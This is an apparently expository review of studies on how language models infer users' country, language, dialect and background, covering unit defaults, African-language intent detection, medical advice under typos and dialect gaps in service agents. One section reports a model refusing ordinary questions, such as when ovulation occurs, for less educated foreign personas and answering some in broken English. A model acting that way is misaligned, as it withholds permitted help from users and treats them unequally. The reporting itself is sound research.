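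The prompts were also unlike most real requests. They were bare noun phrases, whereas a person with a problem usually mentions some clue to their country, such as a currency, a city or the name of a form. Wang and Suresh describe the prompts as probes of what a model does with minimal context, and the rates would probably be lower in longer conversations. The labels depend mainly on one person's judgement. A second coder relabelled 150 responses and agreed on 83.3%, so any one row of the table could be wrong, but labelling errors are not enough to explain the gap between the languages. Finally, a translated prompt differs from the original in more than its language, so the audit measures what happens when people ask in English or in Chinese but does not isolate the effect of language.

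### Recognising the country and using it

Users can also give cues other than language, and Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) varied these in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. Their dataset, CAPRI, has 4,992 short English conversations, each about a picture and ending in a question such as "What is the temperature of the thermometer?" The users come from ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

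Most of the questions ask for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, and the score depends only on whether the model chose the unit or currency of the user's country, not on whether the value is correct. The amount of evidence about the user's country varies. Some prompts contain only the question, or a conversation with no sign of nationality. Others include one or two cues, and in the most explicit ones the user says "I am from France". In one conversation, a customer who wants help with a thermometer gives a name and a phone number. The customer is called Antoine in the French version and Zhang Wei in the Chinese version, and the phone number follows the country's format.

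When asked separately where the user in the same conversations was from, the best model in each family named the right country about 80% of the time with one cue and almost always with two. The choice of units improved much more slowly as cues were added, even though the prompt told the models to suit their answer to the user's "preference and cultural background". When users stated their country, the gap narrowed for every family except Llama.

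Human annotators who had lived in the countries concerned played the part of the chatbot. They chose the expected unit in 91% of conversations set in those countries and in 75% of the American conversations mixed in as a check, so the cues were clear enough for someone who knew the place.

The unit scores need careful interpretation because most of the ten countries use the metric system. Based on the number of conversations on each topic, a program that ignored every cue and always answered in metric units and US dollars would be right in about 74% of conversations. Without cues, the models scored only 30% to 60%, so they were not following that rule consistently. A score that rises as cues accumulate could therefore reflect more consistent use of metric units as well as attention to the user.

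Changing the instructions helped a great deal. When Miao and colleagues let the models reason before answering, they chose the right unit more often. When told to work out the user's background before answering, the models chose the right unit at least as often as they identified the right country. (A model that mistakes a French user for a Belgian still answers in Celsius.) The gap nearly closed for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the largest Qwen and Gemma models, but remained wider for smaller Qwen and Gemma models. These were open or inexpensive models, and the improvement with size suggests that the strongest current systems would do better.

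In a small follow-up that connects this result to the one on language, the researchers translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese and gave them to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Although the language made the country easy to identify, the model still gave 29% of its prices in US dollars when it had no other cue. With a full conversation, the share fell to 5%.

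### Whether there is a single American prior

When models were asked for the user's country without any cue, the most common response was that it was unknown. Models that did name a country mostly chose the United States, and the larger Qwen model did so 94% of the time. Yet the same models mostly used metric units, which Americans rarely use for temperature or distance. For prices, Gemini used US dollars every time, and the other models were similar. Their defaults therefore tended to combine metric units with US dollars, as is normal in Ecuador.

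Miao and colleagues looked for an explanation in a large collection of web text. "USD" appeared about twice as often as all the other currencies in the study combined, which fits the models' default to dollars. But imperial units were much more common than metric ones for speed, at about 70%, and the two were about equally common for size. The models' preference for metric units therefore doesn't simply reflect how often each unit appears in English text.

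All three of CAPRI's results could come from a single probability distribution over the user's country, rather than from separate priors for countries, temperature scales and currencies. Suppose a model gives the United States a probability of 30% and spreads the remaining 70% over metric countries, with no other country or currency above 15%. The most likely country is then the United States, the most likely temperature scale is Celsius, at 70%, and the most likely currency is the dollar. A model that always gives its most likely answer would produce all three results without being inconsistent.

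Even when cues led a model to identify a user as French with near certainty, it often did not answer in Celsius and euros. This suggests that at least some of the models' default units don't depend on a guess about where the user lives. Confirming this would require the probabilities that models assign to each country and unit, because their top answers alone can't distinguish a weak prior that users are American from several unconnected habits.

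The label "American by default" is thus too coarse to predict what a model will do. It fits reasonably well for prices and for tax law in English, but not for temperature. These models would not typically give a bare Fahrenheit figure, like the "350°F" in the earlier example, when shown a thermometer. Questions about ovens may differ because so many online recipes are American.

CAPRI also includes questions with no correct answer, such as whether 6 p.m. is afternoon or evening. If a model already assumed an American user, telling it that the user was American should change its answers less than telling it that the user was Indian or Brazilian. For Qwen and Gemma, specifying an American user changed the answers more than specifying a user from the average country did, but the margins of error are larger than the differences, so this is very weak evidence either way.

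### A wrong prior or an unused cue

Suppose a cook in Cologne mentions her city, asks for an oven temperature and gets an answer in Fahrenheit. The model's expectation of American users may have been too strong for one city name to outweigh, or the model may have linked Cologne to Germany and still answered in Fahrenheit. More examples from German users would help with the first fault but might do little for the second, because the model already had the information and did not use it. An auditor can distinguish the two by asking the model where the cook lives. If it answers "Germany", the expectation of American users does not fully explain the error.

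Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give an example with pumpkins, which are usually green in Japan. GPT-4o gave the answer "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The model contained the local knowledge, but asking in Japanese was not enough to elicit it.

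One study tested seven models on questions with two possible answers, one American and one from a country where people speak Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali. A question might ask which of two names is more likely "here". In one version, the question was in the local language with no other clue, and in another it was in English and began with a statement such as "I live in Turkey". For most models, accuracy was more than 10 points higher when the question stated the country, and for one model in Bengali it was 68 points higher. Larger models had smaller gaps. For Gemma 2, the gap was 35 points in the 9-billion-parameter version and 22 in the 27-billion one.

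That comparison changes two things at once, so some of the gap in Bengali may come from the model reading Bengali badly. A further test makes this less likely to be the main cause. When Veselovsky and colleagues put a single word in front of the question, such as a local dish, currency or city, the gap shrank dramatically for every model and language, even though one word can't improve a model's Bengali. In the Bayesian account, the word was a much stronger cue than the language.

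This seems to contradict the audit of legal questions, where switching to Chinese almost eliminated American answers. Differences in the topics and tests may explain this. Chinese legal vocabulary points strongly to China, whereas a question about a likely first name contains nothing local except its language. The two-answer format also offered an American option every time, and the models were older. Without cultural context, GPT-4o refused to choose an answer for 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names, which is reasonable when a user says "here" and could be anywhere.

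CAPRI's evidence for unused cues has its own weakness, because asking the model directly about the user's country prompts it to consider the question, which it may not have done while reading the thermometer. One way to avoid this is to look inside the model during an ordinary reply, as Kwon (2026) did for a different kind of intent in *They Infer What You Meant*. In his messages, a person shares something they have made and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions of a message about a birdhouse end with the same words ("Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."), and only an earlier clause shows whether the person is proud of it or wants to hear its flaws.

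In all six open models, a linear probe could distinguish the two intents using the model's internal activity, even with wordings absent from the probe's training. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. When people wanted recognition, three of the models still gave unrequested feedback in 35% to 43% of cases, while the other three did so in 7% to 18%. In the smallest Qwen model, the intent became readable several layers before the point where altering the activity changed the reply.

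Strengthening the signal in the three worse models raised the share of suitable replies from around 60% to between 85% and 98%. In the smallest Qwen model, a plain instruction worked about as well (93%), but vaguer advice to consider what the person was looking for lowered the share from 65% to 45%. Strengthening the signal also nearly eliminated criticism that people had asked for in the two Qwen models, cutting it from 77% to 7% in one and from 80% to 12% in the other.

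The intent was just as readable in two models that had not yet been instruction-tuned, which fits the idea that tuning builds on what pretraining supplies. Annotators who reward helpful suggestions could produce a model that recognises a wish for praise and offers suggestions anyway. But Kwon worked alone, used mostly templated messages with two possible intents, and did not vary the instruction data or test country or culture. He used a different method from CAPRI and the flight-recommendation experiments but found the same separation between what a model recognises and how it acts.

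### Defaults about age, income and expertise

A user's country is one of many details that a request can omit. Malaviya and colleagues looked for default assumptions about a wider range of these details. They collected GPT-4o's answers to requests that gave no context, using up to 1,000 requests for each user characteristic, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant each answer would be to different people. An answer about saving money, for example, might score well for a middle-aged professional but badly for a teenager or someone on a low income.

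GPT-4o's answers seemed to suit people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. They also suited readers with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. Some of these defaults could be sensible. An explanation for readers with basic knowledge probably serves more people than one for specialists, even if it leaves out technical detail that a doctor would want.

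Gemini's ratings are weak evidence for the claims about culture and income. Gemini may share GPT-4o's assumptions about what a low-income user needs, for example, in which case it would miss some mismatches and flag others that don't exist. When people rated 25 requests for each of three characteristics, their ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53), and weakly for income (0.28). Malaviya and colleagues say that the conclusion needs stronger agreement between human and model ratings.

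They then told GPT-4o who the user was and had Gemini rate the new answers. If GPT-4o had used this information equally well for everyone, it would have scored about the same for a child as for a pensioner. Its scores often differed considerably, particularly by gender, age group and the length or detail the user wanted, so stating a characteristic did not guarantee a suitable answer. This again looks more like poor use of a cue than a wrong prior, though the result also depends on Gemini's ratings.

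### The objection that adaptation stereotypes people

These studies mostly treat adapting to the user's culture as success, but a model that adapts may assume that everyone is typical of their country. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that heavy personalization can fail to account for people with two cultures, override what a user meant and reinforce stereotypes. They chose units of measurement partly because adapting them is relatively safe.

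Some of CAPRI's cues are personal names. A model scores a point for quoting a price in yuan to a customer called Wang Wei, though many people with that name live in Vancouver. This inference can be statistically unsound as well as rude. Suppose 99% of the people who use a Canadian bank's chatbot live in Canada and 1% live in China, and the name is 50 times as common among the users in China. A user called Wang Wei is still about twice as likely to live in Canada as in China. A postal code, which CAPRI also uses, is much better evidence of where someone lives and doesn't indicate their ancestry.

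Models can still stereotype users when they are told the user's country. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write short stories with and without a statement of where the user lived. Naming the country clearly increased the similarity among stories from the Gemma and Llama models, but the increase was negligible for GPT-4o. A language model used as a judge also rated the stories written with the country stated as more stereotyped.

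A model's picture of a country may be inaccurate. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a survey of cultural values and told them to answer as people from various countries. When told to answer as French people, all eight gave answers closer to the American results than to the French ones. A values survey shows little about how a model interprets requests, but these results are a reason to doubt that a model told "the user is French" will adapt in ways a French person would recognise.

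The main reply to the concern about stereotyping is that a model has no neutral option. If it ignores every sign of where the user lives, it still has to quote a price in some currency and apply some country's employment law, and it will use the ones its training favoured. Refusing to adapt would therefore spare some users a stereotype but treat them as if they lived somewhere else.

A model can avoid much of the problem by adapting only to facts that depend on a user's location, such as the temperature scale used in Lyon or the notice periods for workers in Ontario. These require no assumptions about the user's character. Tastes, beliefs and family life vary so much within a country that even a correct guess about nationality is poor evidence of what someone wants. The model can also state its assumption ("in Ontario, you are entitled to...") or ask, so that the user can correct a wrong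 guess.

Some evidence suggests that models can adapt to a user's country without resorting to clichés. Instead of naming the country in the prompt, Veselovsky and colleagues altered the internal activity of the smaller Gemma model in a direction associated with that country. The resulting stories were nearly as varied as those written without any context, and the judge rated them less stereotyped than stories from prompts that named the country. However, the alteration was less effective than an explicit prompt at adapting the model's answers to the country. On questions about names, the model chose the local answer 61% of the time with neither, 74% with the alteration and 91% when the prompt stated the country. Nobody from the countries concerned read the stories, so it is unknown whether people there would find them less stereotyped.

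## Tests of the same request in other languages, dialects and wordings

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes replied in English to instructions in another language. If a user asked in German how hot the oven should be for a sponge cake, it might answer "Set it to 180°C" in English. That reply would show that the model had understood the German, but a researcher who counted only satisfactory replies would record a failure and might blame the model's comprehension.

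In a paired test, researchers express the same request in different ways and compare one model's answers. A difference in the answers shows that the wording matters, but not whether the model misread the request, lacked the information or wrote a poor answer.

### How a paired test works

Suppose researchers give a model 200 requests in English and the same 200 in Yoruba. It gets 130 right in both languages, 40 right only in English, 10 right only in Yoruba and 20 wrong in both, so it scores 85% in English and 70% in Yoruba. Evidence about the effect of language comes only from the 50 requests with different results, 40 of which the model got right in English. If the researchers had used 200 unrelated requests in each language, the standard error of the 15-point gap would rise from about 3.4 points to 4.1. They also couldn't tell whether the Yoruba requests were harder.

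*MTVA-Bench* (2026) tests the language models inside voice agents. Every model runs on the same scenarios, so comparisons between models are paired. But the tasks differ between languages, so, as its developers acknowledge, the scores by language are not controlled estimates of the effect of language.

Pairing works only if the two versions mean the same thing, and a literal translation may change the meaning. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, give the example of a Japanese employee who is asked whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. and replies "It is possible". In Japanese this can signal hesitation, but an American reading the translation would probably expect the report by then. A model would be right to interpret the two versions differently. Language is also evidence of where a user lives, so some differences between paired answers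 are appropriate.

Even when a request is translated perfectly into Yoruba, a model can understand it and still answer badly. For example, a model might recognise the intent of 95% of requests in English and 90% in Yoruba. It might have the knowledge to answer 90% in either language, but write an acceptable answer 98% of the time in English and only 70% of the time in Yoruba. If these abilities are independent, the model satisfies 84% of English requests and 57% of Yoruba ones. Raising its understanding of Yoruba to the English level would close only 3 points of that 27-point gap.

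Researchers can separate these causes with further tests. If the model can pick the right intent from a list, it has understood the request. If it answers correctly in English, it has the knowledge. If it does worse when someone asks in English for an answer in Yoruba, it has trouble writing Yoruba.

### Recognising intents in African languages

Intent detection comes closest to testing understanding alone. The model reads a request such as "Send 5,000 naira to my sister on Friday" and chooses its purpose, a money transfer, from a fixed list. It doesn't have to write in the user's language or know how Nigerian banks work.

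For *INJONGO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025), native speakers of 16 African languages wrote requests about subjects such as banking, travel and dining. GPT-4o identified the intent of 70.6% of them on average, compared with about 81% in English. Smaller models trained for the task matched GPT-4o in English and beat it in the African languages. The requests in African languages therefore contained enough information for a model to do better than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o also made errors in English, so some of its mistakes had nothing to do with language.

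GPT-4o did much worse at slot filling, which means picking out details such as the amount, the recipient and the day. Its average F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and wrongly identified details, was 26. The format may explain some of the low score, since the task requires a model to mark exact words in a prescribed way. But a model can also recognise the general purpose of a request and still fail to carry it out. Six of the seven models in *MTVA-Bench* earned between 82% and 89% of the available points for choosing the right operation, but their scores for reaching the result the caller wanted ranged from 42% to 73%.

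*AfriqueLLM* (2026) reports INJONGO intent scores by language for several small open models, each given five solved examples first. AfriqueLlama is Llama 3.1 8B with further pretraining for African languages. The table's unweighted average excludes English.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | AfriqueLlama 8B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.2 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 85.8 |
| Swahili | 75.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 90.5 |
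| Hausa | 60.9 | 80.2 | 73.0 | 85.0 |
| Amharic | 42.7 | 78.8 | 73.7 | 83.0 |
| Xhosa | 38.8 | 75.2 | 62.6 | 80.1 |
| Shona | 29.0 | 72.5 | 53.3 | 80.0 |
| Zulu | 34.2 | 65.6 | 57.5 | 73.6 |
| Igbo | 53.6 | 70.8 | 61.8 | 72.6 |
| Kinyarwanda | 31.8 | 62.2 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Yoruba | 42.4 | 73.4 | 38.8 | 67.1 |
| Luganda | 32.6 | 50.2 | 31.9 | 64.5 |
| Sesotho | 28.4 | 63.4 | 35.4 | 59.7 |
| Lingala | 40.5 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 53.4 |
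| Oromo | 18.1 | 59.7 | 20.0 | 48.9 |
| Twi | 32.3 | 22.2 | 25.5 | 47.8 |
| Wolof | 27.3 | 19.8 | 25.8 | 36.2 |
| Ewe | 12.5 | 9.7 | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| Average of the 16 African languages | 37.5 | 57.7 | 46.6 | 64.2 |

The average hides large differences between languages. Gemma 3 12B recognised intents about as well in Hausa as in English, but its score in Ewe was 70 points lower. It scored higher in Swahili than in English, though probably not because it understands Swahili better. Native speakers wrote their own requests instead of translating an English set, so the Swahili requests may have been easier. INJONGO matches intents across languages more closely than it matches sentences, so differences of a few points mean little, but differences in difficulty can't explain the result for Ewe.

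These are mostly failures of understanding, and annotators' assumptions explain them poorly. A model that can't tell whether an Ewe speaker wants to transfer money or book a table has a more basic problem than American assumptions about what people usually want. The AfriqueLlama results also suggest that pretraining is a cause. Further pretraining raised Llama's average score on African languages by 20 points and lowered its English score by 3.5. But scores fell for Ewe, Lingala, Twi and Wolof, perhaps because the added text included little of those languages. The same approach barely changed Gemma 3 12B's average on African languages (64.2 before and 64.3 after).

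Larger models narrowed the gap, though unevenly. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored about 18 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter version on the African average and about 6 points higher in English, but only 4.5 points higher in Ewe. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers two larger commercial models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, on seven tasks in 14 African languages, including intent detection, translation and mathematics. Both did relatively well, but every model tested scored higher in English than its average across the African languages. These overall scores combine understanding with knowledge and generation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 are also several generations old, and the gap may be smaller in the best current systems.

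When a request is spoken, a model can also fail to understand the speech. *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa*, an account from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reports that open models scored close to zero on spoken questions in African languages when they had to answer in their own words. To find out why, the researchers asked models to name the language being spoken. Gemini was right 96% of the time, while two Qwen models were right 2% and 4% of the time. The open models also got most of the words wrong when they transcribed the recordings. They may have lacked knowledge of African cultures too, but they had already failed to understand the questions.

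### Replies in the wrong language

A person who writes to a chatbot in Korean seldom adds "please answer in Korean". The language of the reply is one of the things people leave unstated, and some models used to default to English.

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, sent models prompts in 15 languages and ran a language detector on every line of the replies. A reply passed only if all its lines were in the right language. On average, 46.0% of Llama 3 70B's replies passed, and none of its Korean replies did. For Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released three months later, the average was 99.0%, and every reply to the same Korean prompts passed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o all scored about 99%. The prompts varied between languages, so comparisons between models are more reliable than comparisons between languages.

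The leading models of 2024 thus rarely replied entirely in English, at least when users wrote in the language they wanted back. Models did worse when a prompt in English asked for a reply in another language. The best model passed 95.4% of the time, GPT-4o 92.4% and Llama 3.1 81.4%. With longer, more complex prompts, the best model's score fell to 89.6%. These users had said which language they wanted, so the models didn't have to infer it. When they failed, the models either missed the instruction or switched to English partway through the reply.

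The fault in the earlier Llama models arose during instruction tuning. On prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese, the pretrained version of Llama 2 70B responded in the right language 98.5% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the tuned version. This comparison overstates how well the pretrained model did, because a response can be in the right language without answering the prompt. Marchisio and colleagues note that the pretrained version of Command R, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, often translated an instruction instead of carrying it out.

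They therefore ran a better-controlled experiment, tuning that pretrained model on different data. Before tuning, 86.2% of its replies passed. Training on English-only demonstrations lowered this to 77.8%, and further training on English preferences lowered it to 74.3%. When demonstrations in other languages made up 10% of the data, 98.3% passed. Adding multilingual preference data raised this to 98.9%. Since all these versions started from the same pretrained model, the instruction data must have caused the differences.

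Most of the multilingual examples that fixed the wrong-language replies were machine translations of Dolly and ShareGPT, so they added languages without adding contributors who speak them. A Korean translation of an answer about baking can teach a model to reply in Korean but still give the oven temperature as 350°F. The wrong-language replies were a fault in the instruction data, but correcting them didn't require annotators from Korea, and a model that now answers in fluent Korean may still have American defaults.

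*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B, which had no multilingual instruction tuning, also often switched languages, mostly to English. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) points out that some of the prompts used by Marchisio and colleagues call for a natural mixture of languages and that the detector sometimes makes mistakes. A pass rate of 99% may therefore be effectively perfect, and a difference between 98.6% and 99.3% is not worth interpreting.

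A stray foreign word in an otherwise correct reply has a different cause. Language models choose each word from a range of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. Among Command R's Japanese replies that passed the line check, 96.9% were free of stray English words at the lowest temperature, but only 74.5% were at the highest temperature tested. In a small sample of Chinese replies, the model switched to English at points where many next words were about equally likely. The model had interpreted the request correctly and chosen the right language, so the error came from how it picked individual words, and knowing more about the annotators would not help to predict it.

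### Typos, tone and dialect in English

People who write in English also express the same need in different ways. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether such differences alter medical advice. They took 61 cancer cases with patients' questions generated by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They made nine changes meant to preserve the medical facts, including adding typos or extra spaces, putting everything in lower case, and making the patient sound uncertain or dramatic.

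GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each version. Another copy of Llama 3 8B recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. A model's advice can change even when the message stays the same, so the researchers gave the models each original message several times and measured how much more often the advice changed when the wording changed.

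Typos changed the models' advice on whether to manage the problem at home 7.0 percentage points more often than repeating the request unchanged did. The increase was 6.4 points for extra spaces and 9.8 points for uncertain language. Dramatic language had the largest effect, at 12.9 points. It also led models to recommend home care 5.9 points more often to patients who clinicians said needed more than that.

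The results for typos were weaker than the headline suggests. Typos made the advice less consistent and increased wrong recommendations of home care by 1.8 points, but they did not significantly increase how often models switched to recommending home care or wrongly withheld a visit or a test. Overall accuracy on these two sets of questions did not change. The additional wrong recommendations of home care are still a concern, because wrongly staying at home is usually riskier for a patient than making an unnecessary appointment.

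Some of the changes may also have altered the meaning of the patient's message. Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages to make them uncertain or dramatic, and the dramatic versions were about 10% to 15% longer. A patient who says "I think I might have had some chest pain" gives less definite evidence than one who says "I had chest pain", and a doctor could reasonably treat the two differently. Extra spaces carry no such information, yet they increased wrong recommendations of home care by 3.1 points. This is better evidence of a fault than the larger figure for dramatic language.

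It is unclear whether the models misread symptoms in the altered messages or read everything correctly and then made an unstable decision. A lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain the difference, since the models had the same knowledge in both versions. A second experiment with 1,333 exam-style cases favours instability. Typos lowered diagnostic accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on the conversation format, but writing in capitals or swapping the patient's gender lowered it by about the same amount. If the models had particular trouble reading misspelled words, typos would probably have lowered accuracy more than capitals did. Gourabathina and colleagues also interpret their results as general brittleness.

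Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test these models on medical exam questions, but people use them for different tasks, such as judging how serious a case is. That would be a mismatch between instruction data and use, but the experiment did not vary the training data. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

Typos and extra spaces were meant to represent several groups of patients, but they poorly represent those with limited English. A Brazilian learner might spell every word correctly but write "pretend" to mean "intend", because the Portuguese *pretender* has that meaning. That mistake could mislead a model about what the person wants, whereas a missing letter rarely would. The medical results therefore provide evidence about untidy writing but little about non-native English.

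Dialects raise a similar difficulty. The word-guessing games in American, Indian and Nigerian English were not paired, since each country's players had different conversations. A paired test could take the British cook's question about "the cooker" and change only that word to "the oven". If the model gave slow-cooker settings for "the cooker" and the right temperature for "the oven", it would plainly have misunderstood the word "cooker". Longer passages are harder to match, because a model that rewrites them may caricature the dialect and a speaker who rewrites them may change the content. Studies with live dialect speakers avoid this problem by letting people ask in their own words.

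A model can also understand a dialect perfectly and still treat its speakers unfairly. Gourabathina and colleagues cite research which found that language models associate African American English with racial stereotypes. These stereotypes are about the writer, so better recognition of the dialect would not necessarily remove them.

### The same question from a different user

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) kept the questions the same and changed the short biography in which the user introduced themselves. The multiple-choice questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. One user was a neuroscientist from Boston. Another was Alexei, from a small Russian village, who said "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" The questions were always in standard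 English, so any difference came from the description of the user and not from how they phrased the request.

In one experiment, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies that used similar language and listed the same hobbies but gave different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
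|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 showed no significant difference between these users. Claude did almost as well for the educated Iranian as with no biography, but its score fell by 26 points for the less educated one. Llama's score fell with every biography, including the educated American's, so the extra text seems to have disrupted it whoever the user was. Comparing these scores with the score for no biography would therefore exaggerate how much Llama discriminated between users. On TruthfulQA, however, Llama did better with the less educated Iranian's biography (50.1%) than with none (44.1%).

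In another experiment, which used different biographies of less educated people, GPT-4's SciQ score did fall, from 96.2% to between 93.1% and 94.1%. The drop was similar for American, Iranian and Chinese users. When the biographies described graduate students, GPT-4's scores hardly varied by country, while Claude's were lower for Iranian users but not for Chinese users. The evidence for a general penalty on foreigners is therefore weak. Most of the harm in these tests fell on less educated users, especially if they were also foreign.

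Claude could usually answer the questions it failed, since it answered the same ones correctly for other users. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions that came without a biography. For example, it would not tell one such user when ovulation usually occurs and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. Its reply described the subject of the question, so refusals like this one reflect a poor decision about what the user should hear rather than a failure to understand.

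Other replies suggest that Claude misread the request. When asked how to invest and be sure of beating inflation, it began with the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English" and said that people in its village did not worry about such matters. It had apparently taken the biography as a character to play, which is an odd but not absurd reading, since the prompt did not explain why the biography was there. In another case, Claude addressed Alexei by name and correctly told him that the answer was a bar graph, but still in broken English. A single accuracy score combines these failures with ordinary mistakes.

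Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two ways that human ratings could have contributed. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that match their misconceptions, and training that penalises misinformation may lead a model to withhold answers from people it might mislead. They also acknowledge that the biographies written by language models exaggerate stereotypes. Few people introduce themselves as Alexei did before asking a science question, although a chatbot that stores earlier conversations may have the same kind of information about them.

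## Studies of real users completing tasks

Researchers can rarely tell from chat logs whether users got what they wanted. To find out, they can give participants a goal, let them use the model in their own words, and check whether the participants reach it. In such a study, a cook who gets "350°F" and replies "I meant Celsius" can still succeed after a bad first answer.

These repairs can change a comparison between groups. Suppose a model misreads 30% of requests from each of two groups. If one group corrects 80% of the misreadings and the other corrects 40%, the final failure rates are 6% and 18%. A paired test of first replies alone would find no difference.

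Because researchers assign the goals in these live studies, differences in what people want can't explain a gap between groups. The studies mainly test how people word a request, what they leave out and how they respond to mistakes. They are less realistic than ordinary use because a participant may misread the assigned goal or care about it less than a real customer would.

### Customer service in different varieties of English

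In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to get help from an online shop's AI agent, which was GPT-4o with tools for looking up and changing orders. The tasks came from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. In one, the customer wants to swap a desk lamp for the cheapest one available, have the difference put on a gift card and be told the amount. A program counted a task as a success only if the shop's database ended up exactly right and the agent had given the customer all the required information.

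The study used 18 tasks, and each participant did four. Each group had about 40 people, except the oldest group of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) speakers, which had 22. The American participants were White people who said they mostly used Standard American English and Black people who said they mostly used AAVE. The table shows how often the agent succeeded, and how often it took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging a keyboard for the wrong model.

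| Group | Age | Success | Right action, wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | All | 50.6% | 25.2% |
| Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 24.5% |
| Standard American English | 55 and over | 52.1% | 23.2% |
| AAVE | All | 39.4% | 39.0% |
| AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 36.8% |
| AAVE | 35–54 | 39.9% | 37.8% |
| AAVE | 55 and over | 33.4% | 45.8% |
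| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 33.3% |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 38.5% |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 33.8% |

The 11-point gap between the two American groups was statistically significant. After adjustment for age, education, AI experience and task difficulty, speakers of Standard American English had about 1.8 times the odds of success of AAVE speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points and the odds were about 3.5 times as high, but there were few older AAVE speakers, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

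The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but this is limited evidence of equal treatment. With about 160 conversations per country, a gap between two countries would have to be roughly 11 points to be significant, so a real difference of five or six points could easily have gone undetected.

Most of the dialect gap seems to come from errors in the details of an action, which were 14 points more common for AAVE speakers. The agent left out or garbled required information about equally often for both groups (15.5% and 16.2%). GPT-4o had a similar weakness in African languages, where it recognised the purpose of a request much more reliably than the amount or the recipient.

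The study doesn't establish that GPT-4o misread AAVE. Participants reported their own dialect, and people who speak AAVE at home may type something close to standard English when messaging a shop. On the features that Seshadri and colleagues counted, the two groups' conversations were almost identical. Both averaged about 15 turns and 12 to 13 words per message, and used polite words such as "please" in 19% to 20% of messages. The instructions were also in standard English and sometimes complicated. In one scenario, the customer has won the lottery and wants the most expensive version of everything, but with the shoes in the same size. A participant who forgot to mention the shoes could end up with the wrong pair even if the agent understood every word. Paired dialect tests avoid this problem by fixing the content, but they don't capture natural conversation.

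There is also no evidence that annotators caused the gap. Seshadri and colleagues tested one model, released in 2024, and did not vary its instruction data, so pretraining could equally be the cause.

### Why simulated users hide the gap

Developers seldom test agents on hundreds of people. They usually have another language model play the customer, as τ-bench normally does, which is cheap and easy to repeat. Seshadri and colleagues chose their 18 tasks by running such simulations with GPT-4o in both roles. They ran each task five times and picked three tasks at each possible success rate, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, so the average with simulated users was 50%. The success rate was almost exactly the same with real speakers of Standard American English, but about 11 points lower with AAVE speakers. A developer who saw only the simulated average would have no reason to suspect this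 difference.

An average can also look right because errors cancel out. To prevent this, the study used a version of expected calibration error, a measure of how closely predictions match results:

ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks of difficulty i, sᵢ is its rate with simulated users on the same tasks, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that difficulty. Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated users never did, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated users succeeded 60% of the time. The simulated rates are therefore 30.8 points too low on the first group of tasks and 21.0 points too high on the second. These errors average about 5 points if their signs are kept, but 25.9 points if the signs are ignored.

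Across all difficulty levels, the error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians and 18.9 for both Indians and AAVE speakers.

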